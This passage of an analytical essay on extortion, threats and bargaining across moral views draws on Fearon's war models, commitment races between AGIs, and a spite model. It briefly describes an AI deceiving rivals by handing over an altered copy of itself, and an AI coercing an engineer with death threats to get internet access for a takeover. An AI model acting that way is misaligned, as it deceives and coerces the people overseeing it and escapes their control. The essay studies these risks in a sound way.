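Some philosophers think that no finite w is high enough for the worst suffering. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that some plausible-looking principles lead to this conclusion. One is that some lives are so terrible that, given enough of them, no number of mildly bad lives would be worse. Another is that adding any number of happy lives makes things worse if enough bad lives are added with them, even if those lives are only mildly bad. Combined with some more technical principles, these imply that no amount of happiness could make up for enough of the terrible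 lives, because otherwise happiness could make up for them but not for something less bad.

Total utilitarians can accept the second premise because, on their view, enough small harms outweigh any fixed amount of happiness. They reject the first because enough small harms can also be worse than any fixed number of terrible lives. Most people find that hard to believe, and the strength of Mogensen's argument depends largely on whether they are right to doubt it.

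A view with a sharp threshold has its own problem, because it implies that we should accept a vast amount of suffering just below the threshold to prevent a tiny amount just above it, even though the two are almost equally intense.

If some suffering is beyond compensation and resources can produce it, k has no upper limit. On other views, k may not exist. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, the philosopher Clark Wolf thinks that pleasure is good and pain is bad but that they cannot cancel each other out. We would then have no common scale for dividing one by the other.

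### Are the worst things as hard to find as the best?

The badness ratio compares extremes that may never occur. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the best uses of resources are rare. They suspect that most possible uses have almost no value, while a few are far better than the rest. They point to a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

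The worst uses might be as rare as the best ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the worst experiences, too, are far worse than most others. If extreme badness also required many factors to line up, a careless or ignorant person would be about as unlikely to create the worst outcome as the best one. The multiplicative model does not settle this, because a single failure only reduces the value to zero.

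Althaus suggests that there may be many more kinds of future that at least 99.5 percent of people would consider extremely bad than kinds that as many would consider extremely good. If so, very bad outcomes would be easier to identify, and a threatener would need little insight into the target's philosophy to find something the target dreads. But the threatener would probably dread these outcomes too, which would make them more reluctant to carry out the threat and make the threat harder to believe.

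Another difference is that a threatener aims at the target's values, while most other people do not. Suppose k is 1 for Bob, and people pursuing their own ends use resources in ways that are on average 1 percent as good, by his standards, as the best possible use. If Alice could do something even 10 percent as bad as the worst possible use, each unit she used for the threat would do ten times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. These numbers are invented, but threats could do disproportionate harm in this way even if the best and worst things were equally hard to find.

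### Causing harm, destroying goods and withholding them

MacAskill and Moorhouse have the impression that threats of specific harm give the most leverage for a given amount of resources, but they do not work this out. The claim is easiest to check by assuming that Alice and Bob both have linear values, that the best use of one unit of resources is worth 1 to each of them, and that carrying out each threat would use one unit of Alice's resources.

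If Alice threatens to spend one unit of resources on what Bob considers the worst possible use, he stands to lose k. If she threatens to cancel a project that they both consider the best possible use of one unit, he stands to lose 1. Threatening harm therefore gives her more leverage than threatening to withhold goods only if k is greater than 1. For a symmetric hedonist who accepts Shulman's argument, the two threats give equal leverage. In practice, Alice may have little to withhold, because if the best uses are rare, she probably wasn't going to fund one anyway.

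Destruction is harder to rank. If one unit of resources can destroy goods that took m units to make, and those goods were the best possible, Bob stands to lose m. With Alice's button, m was 20, which is more than the k of 4 to 10 that MacAskill's weights would give, but less than 100. So causing harm does not always give more leverage than destruction, and someone with a low k may have more to fear from destruction.

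But destruction is limited in two ways that causing harm is not. Alice can destroy only what Bob has, whereas she can keep threatening new harms for as long as she has resources. She also has to get past Bob's defences to destroy his goods, but she can mistreat animals on her own land. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that solar systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case m could be very low for goods that Bob keeps in his own solar system.

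## Why would threats ever be carried out?

Alice profits from her threat only if Bob gives in. If he refuses to pay her $1,000 and she presses her button, she ends up $1,500 worse off than if he had paid, and he ends up $9,000 worse off. Both can work this out in advance, so it is puzzling that anyone ever carries out a threat.

Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each side $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b.

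Fearon shows that such deals exist whenever war is costly, the states do not enjoy gambling and they can divide the prize finely enough. To explain war, we therefore need to know what stops them from reaching or keeping one of these deals. Fearon's two main explanations are that each side may know something the other does not and have a reason to bluff about it, or that one side may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

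### A sensible threat that ends badly

Alice's button illustrates the first answer. Suppose she has signed a contract that forces her to press it if Bob refuses her demand. Giving in would have a hidden cost for Bob on top of the payment, because it would encourage other people to threaten him. Alice thinks there is a 75 percent chance that this cost is $2,000 and a 25 percent chance that it is $7,000. Bob will pay if the payment and the hidden cost add up to less than the $10,000 he would otherwise lose. An ordinary Bob, whose hidden cost is $2,000, would therefore pay any demand below $8,000, while a stubborn Bob, whose hidden cost is $7,000, would pay only demands below $3,000.

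Alice could ask for $2,900 and be sure of getting it. If she asks for $7,900, only an ordinary Bob will pay, but on average she makes

0.75 × $7,900 − 0.25 × $500 = $5,800

This is twice as much, so she asks for $7,900. But Bob is stubborn. Giving in would cost him $14,900, so he refuses, and the contract forces Alice to press the button. Asking for $7,900 was a good bet for Alice, and neither of them reasoned badly, but they would both have been better off if she had asked for $2,900.

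She could not have solved the problem by starting with a high price and lowering it, because an ordinary Bob would have refused the first price and waited for the lower one.

Fearon proves a similar result about a state that seizes territory without knowing how much its neighbour would mind a war. If a war would do the state itself little enough harm, its best choice always carries some risk of one. Alice's better bet is the larger demand if she is at least 41 percent sure that Bob is ordinary. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, she would have to be at least 62 percent sure. Threats with a high leverage ratio are therefore dangerous in a second way, because they make it worthwhile to demand more than the target may be willing to pay.

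A stubborn Bob would like to tell Alice about his hidden cost, but she has no reason to believe him, because an ordinary Bob would tell her the same story to get the lower price. In Fearon's model, if statements are costless, an aggressor that doesn't pick its demands at random makes the same demand whatever the other state announces. A costly signal, such as mobilising troops, is more convincing because a less determined state might not want to send it. But some of these signals are convincing because they raise the risk of war.

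In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon notes that the warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Ten years earlier, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions by explaining why its chances were better than Russia believed, but this would have helped Russia prepare for the attack.

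### Deals that one side would break

Two sides may be unable to make peace even if neither has secrets. Suppose two states share $100 a year for ten years, the winner of a war would take everything from then on, and war would cost each side $200. State A has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year, but its chance will rise to 80 percent next year and stay there.

If state B attacks now, it can expect $500 (70 percent of $1,000, minus the cost of the war), and A can expect $100. Both would do better if A paid B $60 every year. But from next year B could expect to lose money by fighting, so A could stop paying and keep everything. B can therefore rely only on a payment this year, which can be at most $100, so it attacks.

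Fearon stresses that a state in B's position fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. So people may start a fight because they expect to be easy to extort later.

Extortion also creates a simpler commitment problem, since Alice still has her button after Bob has paid. If he expects her to come back every year for another $1,000, he may refuse a demand that he would meet if she made it only once. Fearon gives a similar explanation of why Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939. The Finns feared that Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

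Fearon also considers prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but doubts that they explain many wars, because states can usually add money to a deal or draw lots. But he mentions abortion as a domestic issue that might not allow compromise. If moral disputes are often like this, indivisibility could matter more for moral trade than for war.

These explanations show how rational parties can end up fighting, but they do not predict how often. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular war breaks out. The outcome of Alice's bet also depends partly on chance, since an observer who knew everything she knew could say only that there was a 25 percent chance of disaster.

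### What better disclosure and commitment would fix

If threats are carried out because of hidden information and unreliable promises, agents who could prove what they knew and bind themselves to agreements might avoid this. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines how far this would work for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. It lists the ways agents who maximise expected value can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than some alternative.

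| Cause of conflict | Would disclosure remove it? | Would commitment remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Yes, if the agents can verify it | Not alone, but it can make disclosure safe |
| Inability to promise peace | No | Yes |
| A prize that nobody can divide | No | Yes, if the agents can draw lots |
| Settling into a stable but worse outcome | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Incompatible commitments | No | No, and it may make them more likely |
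| Fear that the other side punishes cooperators | No | No |

Clifton and colleagues think the fourth cause and the last one are unlikely. Some agents, such as very spiteful ones, would rather fight than accept any deal. The paper treats these agents separately, because conflict is not a loss for them.

Disclosure can work even if nobody wants to be open. Suppose Bob could prove the size of his hidden cost to Alice. A stubborn Bob would do so to get the lower price. Alice would then assume that a Bob who offered no proof was ordinary, and would charge him $7,900. Economists call this process unravelling, because the agents with the strongest positions reveal them first, which leaves the next strongest with nothing to gain from silence, and so on.

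Unravelling breaks down if the proof would also expose a weakness, as it would have for Japan in 1904. Clifton and colleagues suggest that two AGIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the originals needed to reach a deal. An agent could also reveal its secrets only after the other side had made a binding commitment not to exploit them. In theory, agents who can do this always have a peaceful deal available.

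However, avoiding conflict this way may mostly benefit the extorter. With disclosure, Alice never has to press the button, and her average gain rises from $5,800 to $6,650. An ordinary Bob pays as much as before. A stubborn Bob loses $9,900 (his payment of $2,900 plus the hidden cost) instead of $10,000. Bob is still far worse off than if Alice had never made a demand.

The ability to make binding commitments can even increase the number of threats that are carried out. If Alice had not signed the contract, she would have had no reason to press the button after Bob refused. Clifton and colleagues warn that more credible commitments could embolden people to make threats, which could increase total losses from conflict. They report that unpublished modelling at their organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, supports this.

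The remaining problem is incompatible commitments. Fearon assumed that states would find a good outcome if a stable one was available, but Clifton and colleagues assume only that each agent does what seems best given its beliefs about the others. Two such agents may commit to demands that cannot both be met, and more reliable promises will only make those demands harder to abandon.

### Commitment races

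Kokotajlo (2019) explains in *The Commitment Races problem* why agents might bind themselves too early. He considers agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it worries enough about its reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does.

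This is why throwing away the steering wheel helps a driver in Chicken, a game in which two cars head straight at each other. But if both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash.

The timing of commitments matters only because it affects who learns of whose commitment. An agent that studies its rival before committing may discover that the rival has already made a demand, and then its best response is to yield. So it has a reason to commit before it looks, and even before it has thought very hard. Kokotajlo argues that such agents would benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but that each has an incentive to commit early.

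The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example in which two AI systems compete for a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Because it takes time for either system to verify what the other has done, both might lock in the demand before discovering that the other has done the same. Their demands would then total 120 percent of the resource.

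Two systems can end up in conflict without either being stupid. Suppose, for illustration, that a system that asks for 40 percent always gets it, and that if both ask for 60 percent, the resulting conflict leaves them with nothing. Asking for 60 percent is then the better bet for a system that thinks there is more than a two in three chance that its rival will ask for only 40. If each system puts that chance at 75 percent, both will ask for 60 and get nothing.

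Even agents that only want to protect themselves can have this problem. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks bullying means demanding more than Nash's bargaining theory allows. The other uses a rival theory, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and their earlier resolutions force them into all-out war.

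One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to make binding commitments, whereas an AGI might do so by altering its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he considers her lucky that she could not commit to it. Concern for reputation might also restrain AGIs less than people, especially if a single threat could be devastating. But he says he holds these claims weakly and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

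### Would greater intelligence end costly conflict?

There are good reasons to expect very capable agents to do better than states have. If they could read each other's code, each could promise to cooperate if the other had made the same promise. This would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties are better off if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better by cheating. Two AGIs could also replace themselves with a jointly built successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, an arrangement sometimes called a value handshake.

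In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) accepts much of this but argues that it solves only one kind of problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both parties would sign the same contract if they could. When they bargain over a resource, there are many possible contracts, and each party prefers a different one. Greater intelligence helps the parties carry out an agreement but does not obviously help them choose the same one.

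DiGiovanni argues that intelligent agents who make fair demands and reject unfair ones will avoid conflict only if nearly everyone does the same and has compatible ideas of fairness, or if the others adjust their demands to suit. A fair agent refuses to adjust its own policy because it fears exploitation, and it can't be confident that a greedy agent won't reason the same way.

A proposal from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which DiGiovanni discusses, would allow for some disagreement about fairness. Each side starts with the deal it considers fair, perhaps one worth 100 to each of them. It then offers a series of concessions, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. If the two sides' ideas of fairness are not too far apart, they will meet at a deal that is somewhat wasteful but better than fighting. Neither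 side gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness, because the other side's concessions never give it more than it would have received under the deal the other side considered fair.

A party might still refuse to take part in a procedure that makes conflict less damaging, because it expects its rival to make bolder demands as a result. The rival could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which is harder to verify than its current demands.

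DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Aggressive demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer agents will accept them. This seems a good reason to think that mature, well-informed systems would rarely carry out threats against each other. It is less reassuring about an agent that has little to lose or is wrongly convinced that others will back down.

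The optimistic case also depends on each side being able to inspect a genuine copy of the other. An AGI could hand over an altered copy of itself, or hide a second system that would act differently. A trusted third party that ran both systems could vouch for the copies, but rivals would first have to agree on who that should be. Greater intelligence could improve both deception and detection, and it is unclear which would improve more. Clifton and colleagues add that some facts may be too complex to disclose. The only way to learn how willing a vast civilisation is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of what it would do.

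Inspection may be especially difficult between AI systems and people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms would be unusually strong in this case. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Rapid growth in AI capabilities would also create the problem that states A and B faced, since people could not rely on a bargain with a party that would soon be much stronger. Goldstein suggests remedies including better measurement of AI capabilities and a cap on how fast they grow.

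The most dangerous period may come early, before AI systems are good at any of this. Clifton and colleagues point out that the ability to start a destructive conflict could arrive well before the ability to build transparent successors or examine a rival's inner workings. A system that knew how to make itself more transparent might still put it off if the work was slow and a competitor was using the time to get ahead. DiGiovanni is particularly concerned that early systems, or the people in charge of them, will hastily make crude commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off. If the commitments were unbreakable, later and wiser systems would have to carry them out.

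## Which moral views are easiest to extort?

Alice could get nothing from Bob by threatening to mistreat cattle if he did not mind cattle being mistreated. Someone as wealthy as Bob but with different values might be safe from her or an even better target. A person's exposure to extortion depends on how much harm, by that person's standards, a threatener can do with a given amount of resources, how much the person has to give, how readily they give it, and whether they can or will threaten back.

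These factors roughly match the ratios that Baumann uses in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. The leverage ratio is the harm to the target divided by what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. The target's wealth limits what a threatener can gain, and a counterthreat raises what the threatener can lose. The target's readiness to give in depends partly on how the loss from giving in compares with the threatened harm, and partly on the target's temperament and principles.

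The table compares four kinds of agents. The linear symmetric agent gives suffering and happiness equal weight and always has a use for more resources. The self-interested agent cares about its own life and a few people it loves.

| Agent | Harm per unit of cost | What it has to give | How readily it gives | Threatening back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | High, with no ceiling | Nearly everything it owns | Readily, if it has few other uses for resources | Costly if it means causing suffering |
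| Linear symmetric | Moderate, with no ceiling | Everything it owns | Reluctantly, because every concession costs it full value | Possible, though an altruist may refuse |
| Bounded | High or low, depending on whether badness has a ceiling | Everything beyond what it needs | Very readily, until it reaches what it needs | Possible |
| Self-interested | Very high for threats to its life, close to zero for harm to strangers | Its own wealth and anything in its care | Readily, to save itself or someone it loves | Usually willing |

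Real people fit these types only loosely. Knutsson and Vinding stress that views can be suffering-focused to different degrees, and that some concern virtues such as compassion, or several principles that people must balance, as well as consequences. The table describes an agent that cares only about consequences and for whom twice as much suffering is always twice as bad.

### A small threatener and a rich target

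Suppose a threatener controls 1 percent of all resources and its target controls 30 percent. Both have linear values, and neither values what the other would do with its share. The threatener commits to spending everything it has on whatever the target considers worst, unless the target hands over some of its resources.

How bad this would be depends on the badness ratio, k, which is the harm that resources could do in their worst use divided by the good they could do in their best use. If k is 1, the threatener's 1 percent of the world's resources could do as much harm as another 1 percent could do good, so the target would concede at most 1 percent, a thirtieth of what it owns. If k is 100, the threatener could do as much harm as all the world's resources could do good. This is more than three times the good the target could do with its 30 percent, so a target that took the threat at face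 value would give up its whole share.

A target would rather pay less than its maximum. Under the bargaining theory used to value Alice's button at $4,750, the target pays half the difference between the harm to it and the cost to the threatener, up to everything it owns. All figures below are percentages of the world's resources.

| k | Harm to the target | Most the target would concede | Payment on the bargaining theory |
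|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |

When k is 1, the threatener gains nothing, because the threat's leverage ratio is only 1. MacAskill's weights would put k between 4 and 10, where the threatener could multiply its wealth several times but the target would keep most of its share. The target loses everything once k reaches 61.

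A target with a k of 100 might give in even if it thought the threat was probably a bluff. Its critical risk, the chance of punishment above which complying is better, would be 30 percent for a demand for everything it owned and only 3 percent for a demand for a tenth of that.

Taking a threat at face value also means trusting that the threatener won't make another one after it is paid. A threatener that received the full 30 percent would control 31 percent, and could do 31 times as much harm. The original target would have nothing left to pay with, but others who shared its values might. Baumann similarly argues in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that paying ransoms to terrorists makes them more powerful, which is bad for the government that pays even if nobody else learns of it. So the concessions in the table make sense only if the threatener can also bind itself not to make further threats.

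### Fighting back without causing suffering

A target with 30 times the threatener's wealth ought to be able to defend itself. Suppose it commits to spending 5 percent of the world's resources on retaliation, which would hurt the threatener as much as losing the same amount. If k is 100 and the original threat is carried out, the threatener would now lose 6 and the target 105, so the leverage ratio would fall from 100 to 17.5.

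However, if k is 100 because the target gives suffering so much weight, the target would do better to threaten to destroy or withhold something the threatener wants than to threaten to cause suffering. If the target spent the 5 percent on causing as much suffering as possible, the retaliation would be five times as bad by its own standards as the threat it was meant to deter. A threatener who understood this would not expect the target to go through with it.

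Tomasik recommends a mild version of this. He advises people who want to reduce suffering to start by giving some help to people with other values, and to withdraw it temporarily from those who don't help in return. This sanction causes no suffering, but it deters only those who have something to gain from cooperation, and a threatener with linear values may gain little from it.

### What suffering-focused agents can spare

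Tomasik also points out that some suffering-focused agents need few resources for themselves. Negative utilitarians, who think morality is about reducing suffering, would want enough computing power to work out how to reduce it. But they don't want to fill the cosmos with anything, so they could give away most of what they controlled.

In one of Tomasik's examples, several factions want to run programs that contain suffering processes. The negative utilitarians persuade them to use programs that do not suffer but need slightly more resources, and give them stars and planets in return. Both sides gain, which makes this a good example of moral trade.

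The same facts would interest an extorter, because one party has stars that it hardly needs and is known to give them away in return for less suffering. A faction that had never wanted to run the programs could announce that it was about to. This is the problem of Ord's opportunistic meat-eater again, except that the party being threatened is willing to give up much more.

Suffering-focused agents are harder to extort than they look, for two reasons. A strict negative utilitarian does not value good things for their own sake, so a threat to destroy or withhold them works only if those things were helping to prevent suffering. These agents also have other uses for their resources as long as a lot of preventable suffering remains. An agent that could use a star to prevent more suffering than the extorter was threatening to cause would do better to keep it. Suffering-focused agents would therefore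 be easiest to extort in a future where they had already solved most of the problems they cared about.

### The contented are exposed too

Bounded values limit how much worse a threatener can make things only if they include a lower bound. Many bounded views cap only goodness, and on these views k rises as a society gets richer.

A view's vulnerability to extortion also depends on whether it aggregates goods and bads jointly or separately, a distinction drawn by Moorhouse and MacAskill. On a joint view, one subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the cap, so a society with far more good than it needs to reach the cap can absorb much harm with almost no loss. On a separate view, surplus happiness in one place does not make up for misery in another, so the surplus does not weaken the threat.

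Bounded agents also give up a lot when threatened. Suppose the target with 30 percent of the world's resources scores its situation out of 100, and gets 99 points from the first 1 percent of resources and one point from the other 29 percent. It would hand over all 29 percent to prevent a harm it counted as a loss of two points. A linear symmetric target would give the same small threatener at most 1 percent.

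In an online *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone even easier to please. This person needs only their own "neck of the woods" to be how they want it, and the rest of the future to avoid things they find morally repugnant. Trade could satisfy them with very few resources. But the second condition covers the whole universe, so anyone anywhere could threaten to break it.

Self-interested people have few such worries about distant places, but they can be threatened with harm to themselves and usually to their families. A weapon costs very little compared with what most people would pay to save their own life or their child's. Tomasik suggests that many egoists would be content with one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten as backups. Such an egoist would have good reason to give up a galaxy to protect the copies. This may change as people get richer.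 Moorhouse and MacAskill think that great wealth could draw people towards whichever of their desires are hardest to satisfy, including selfish ones, and a person who always wanted more copies would be less willing to give up the galaxy.

Self-interested people may also give away things that matter more to others than to themselves. Baumann imagines an AI system that needs internet access to take over the world. It tells Bob, an engineer on the project, that if he refuses to connect it and it ever takes over some other way, it will kill him. Bob does not want the system to take over, but he cares much more about surviving. The bank teller who handed over the bank's cash was in a similar position. An engineer who cared about everyone's life as much as his own would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

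### Are scope-sensitive altruists especially exploitable?

Scope-sensitive altruists care about a million victims roughly a million times as much as about one. We might expect them to be easy to extort because further harm never stops mattering to them, and because a threatener can use anyone's suffering against them. A kidnapper has to find someone the target loves, but a thoroughgoing altruist can be extorted with threats to any stranger or animal, or even to the threatener himself. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention in passing that Bob might ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, in a way that distresses her. Such a request is legal, and it works only on people who care how Bob feels.

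Altruists may also be unwilling to make threats themselves, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect is true of people with good values. This is plausible but far from certain. An altruist who thinks only about consequences might threaten others freely if she believed it would do enough good, and a selfish person might have been brought up to think threats are shameful.

The lack of a ceiling matters less than it seems, because a threatener's resources limit the harm anyway. In the example with 1 percent and 30 percent, a linear altruist with a k of 1 would give up less than any of the others, because she badly wants to use everything she has and has no surplus to concede. Scope sensitivity becomes dangerous when it is combined with a high k, or when the threatener is very large.

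Whether altruists are the most exposed also depends on whether one counts the resources a target loses or how bad the outcome is by its own standards. The bounded target in the earlier example loses nearly all its resources but only one point in 100 by its own standards. A suffering-focused target that refuses the demand keeps its resources but may face an outcome it considers worse than losing them all. An extorter looking for easy gains would prefer the bounded target, but someone worried about how badly the future could go by the target's standards should worry more about the suffering-focused target.

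A target's vulnerability to extortion also depends on how it responds to threats, which its values do not settle. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some decision theories are more vulnerable to threats than others. An agent that considers only what its choice would cause will give in to a credible threat, like the agents in Kokotajlo's commitment races. Another agent with the same values might refuse if it thinks that a threatener would have foreseen the refusal and left it alone. This separation between values and responses to threats is very clear in artificial agents, since a designer can write down which threats to obey. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) does this for a language model through prompts.

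People can be stubborn for moral reasons too. Tomasik cites research on sacred values, which suggests that offering people money to violate such a value makes them less willing to compromise, although they may give up one sacred value for another. Someone who holds animals sacred might be horrified by Alice's threat and still find it unthinkable to pay her. Alice would then gain nothing, but the animals would be safe only if she had known this beforehand. Stubbornness reduces an extorter's expected gain, but it doesn't reduce the harm if the extorter misjudges the target and carries out the threat.

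The claim that scope-sensitive altruists are especially exploitable seems too broad. It holds for suffering-focused agents who are rich, peaceable and inclined to judge each threat on its own, but not for a symmetric altruist facing a small threatener. An altruist whose own life is in danger may even be harder to exploit than other agents.

### Holding values and advertising them

Being easy to exploit does not make a moral view false. Kidnappers can extort parents because parents love their children, but that does not make children matter less. Someone who holds an exploitable view may still have reason not to spread it. If more concern about suffering led to more threats, and these caused more suffering than the concern prevented, spreading the view would be counterproductive by its own standards.

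Several suffering-focused writers have discussed this problem, and they do not treat it as decisive. Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, is mildly optimistic about spreading values such as concern for all sentient beings. If more people hold these values, more people will act on them, which seems good in many possible futures. He argues that even a small minority might achieve a lot, just as basic welfare laws prevent much of the suffering of farmed animals in societies that care fairly little about them. He adds that there are reasons to think advocacy is less reliably good than it appears, but does not explain them.

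*Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that spreading one's values makes extorters more likely to target them instead of someone else's, because extorters will look for whichever target they think is most vulnerable. But a value that many powerful agents share also has more defenders, and the threatener may share it too. Baumann calls this a weak argument for advocacy and does not know whether it outweighs the danger of attracting threats.

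Together, these two effects suggest that a moral view might be most exposed to extortion when it has an intermediate level of support. If nobody with resources cares about a kind of suffering, an extorter gains nothing by threatening to cause it. If almost everyone cares, the extorter will find few allies and many enemies. The most tempting target is a wealthy minority surrounded by indifferent people. Unfortunately, on Baumann's account, successful advocacy would produce something close to this, since he expects a minority to be enough for much of the benefit and thinks it may be best to promote neglected causes such as concern for digital minds.

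Baumann doubts that promoting compassion would provoke a movement for the opposite, because hardly anyone wants less welfare in the world. This is a fair answer to the worry about a backlash, but it helps less against extortion, because an extortionist doesn't have to want less welfare. Alice has nothing against cattle and just doesn't care about them, and a great many people feel the same way about digital minds.

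*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests hiding or misrepresenting one's values so that extorters cannot find the most effective threat. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the idea that being known as an altruist can be a disadvantage. It examines a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cooperates with some probability and knows exactly how altruistic the other is. If a player loses more by cooperating with a cheat than they would gain by cheating a cooperator, they cooperate less often the more altruistic their opponent is. If the gain from cheating is larger, they cooperate more often the more altruistic their opponent is. The model does not include threats, so it supports the worry about extortion only indirectly.

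Hiding one's values makes moral trade difficult. Victoria could not have made her deal with Paul without telling him that she cared about animals, and the negative utilitarians in Tomasik's example could not bargain for gentler programs without revealing what they valued. Secrecy also rules out honest argument, and Tomasik thinks open moral debate often benefits people on all sides because most of them want better-informed views.

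It may be better to promote opposition to extortion itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes between disapproving of what a threatener threatens to do and disapproving of making such threats. People who don't care about insects will not object to harming them, but they might still punish someone who threatened to do so if they thought extortion was wrong. A norm against extortion would protect unusual values as well as popular ones. It would also appeal to anyone who was unsure whether they would make or receive future threats, although each person would be tempted to leave enforcement to others. Baumann expects the most vulnerable agents to contribute the most, because they have the most to gain.

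Agents may not always be able to hold values without advertising them. If advanced agents can read each other's code, as some proposals for avoiding conflict require, an agent with a high k will reveal it. The people who build such agents could not protect them by keeping their values secret, so they would have to decide how the agents should respond to threats at the same time as they decided what the agents should care about.

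## What happens when an actor wants others to suffer?

Pressing the button costs Alice $500, and she gains nothing from Bob's loss, so she always hopes that he will give in. Other people might press it because they want him to lose. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. It might be spiteful towards everyone, towards one group, or only towards those who have wronged it, in which case it is vengeful. A sadist takes pleasure in others' suffering, whereas a spiteful rival might be content to see Bob poor without wanting him to be in pain.

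Spite can look like punishment. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, distinguish them by motive. Punishment is meant to change what the target does next, while a spiteful agent wants the harm for its own sake. They cite an experiment in which chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's food if the partner had stolen from them. In another experiment, capuchin monkeys took away a partner's food whenever the partner had more, regardless of how the partner got it.

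Alice's motive affects whether Bob should believe her. If she is an ordinary extorter, he may doubt that she will press the button after he refuses. If she is a sadist, he will expect her to press it, but he may not trust her to leave it alone after he pays, because she would still enjoy pressing it. If she is vengeful, she wants to hurt Bob only if he refuses, so he can believe both her threat and her promise, which makes vengefulness more useful to an extorter than sadism.

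### A model of spite

A simple way to represent spite is to subtract some multiple, s, of what the other side gets:

payoff = own share − s × other side's share

An agent with an s of 0 cares only about its own share. At 0.5, it would give up as much as 50 cents to cost the other side a dollar. At 1, it cares only about its lead over the other side, and above 1, it would give up more than a dollar to cost the other side a dollar.

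Suppose two sides can split a pie of 100 or fight over it, and a fight leaves each with 30 on average. Fighting is worth 30 − 30s to a side with spite s, and a split that gives it x is worth x − s(100 − x). It prefers the split, or is indifferent, if

x ≥ (30 + 70s)/(1 + s)

| s | Least the side will accept | Room for a deal if the other side has no spite | Room for a deal if the other side is equally spiteful |
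|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 (only an even split) |
| 2 | 56.7 | 13.3 | No deal |
| 4 | 62 | 8 | No deal |

If only one side is spiteful, a deal is always possible, because however large its s is, that side will accept some share below 70, and the other will accept 30. If both have an s above 1, each needs more than half the pie, so no split satisfies both. When their levels of spite differ, a deal is possible as long as the product of their s values is at most 1. For example, a side with an s of 4 could only just reach a deal with a side whose s was 0.25.

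Fearon's argument that rational states can avoid war relies on war being wasteful. But when both sides have an s above 1, a more destructive war appeals to them more. Suppose both have an s of 2 and there is 100 to divide. An even split is worth −50 to each, a fight is worth −30, and destroying everything is worth 0. The only deals both would accept destroy at least 40 of the 100, and if they shared the remainder equally, both would prefer that nothing remained.

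Milder spite can also cause fights, because it leaves less room for mistakes. Two sides with an s of 0.5 have a range of only 13 in which to find a deal, and neither may know how spiteful the other is. Macé and colleagues similarly explain that a spiteful agent minds the destruction less and enjoys winning more. But a reputation for spite can get a side a better deal. If one side has an s of 1, the other has an s of 0, and they settle in the middle of the range, the spiteful side gets 60 instead of 50.

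### The price of buying off a sadist

If Alice has some spite towards Bob, his loss of $10,000 is worth $10,000 × s to her. With an s above 0.05, she would rather press the button than leave it alone, even if she had nothing to demand. To stop her, Bob has to pay at least

($10,000 × s − $500)/(1 + s)

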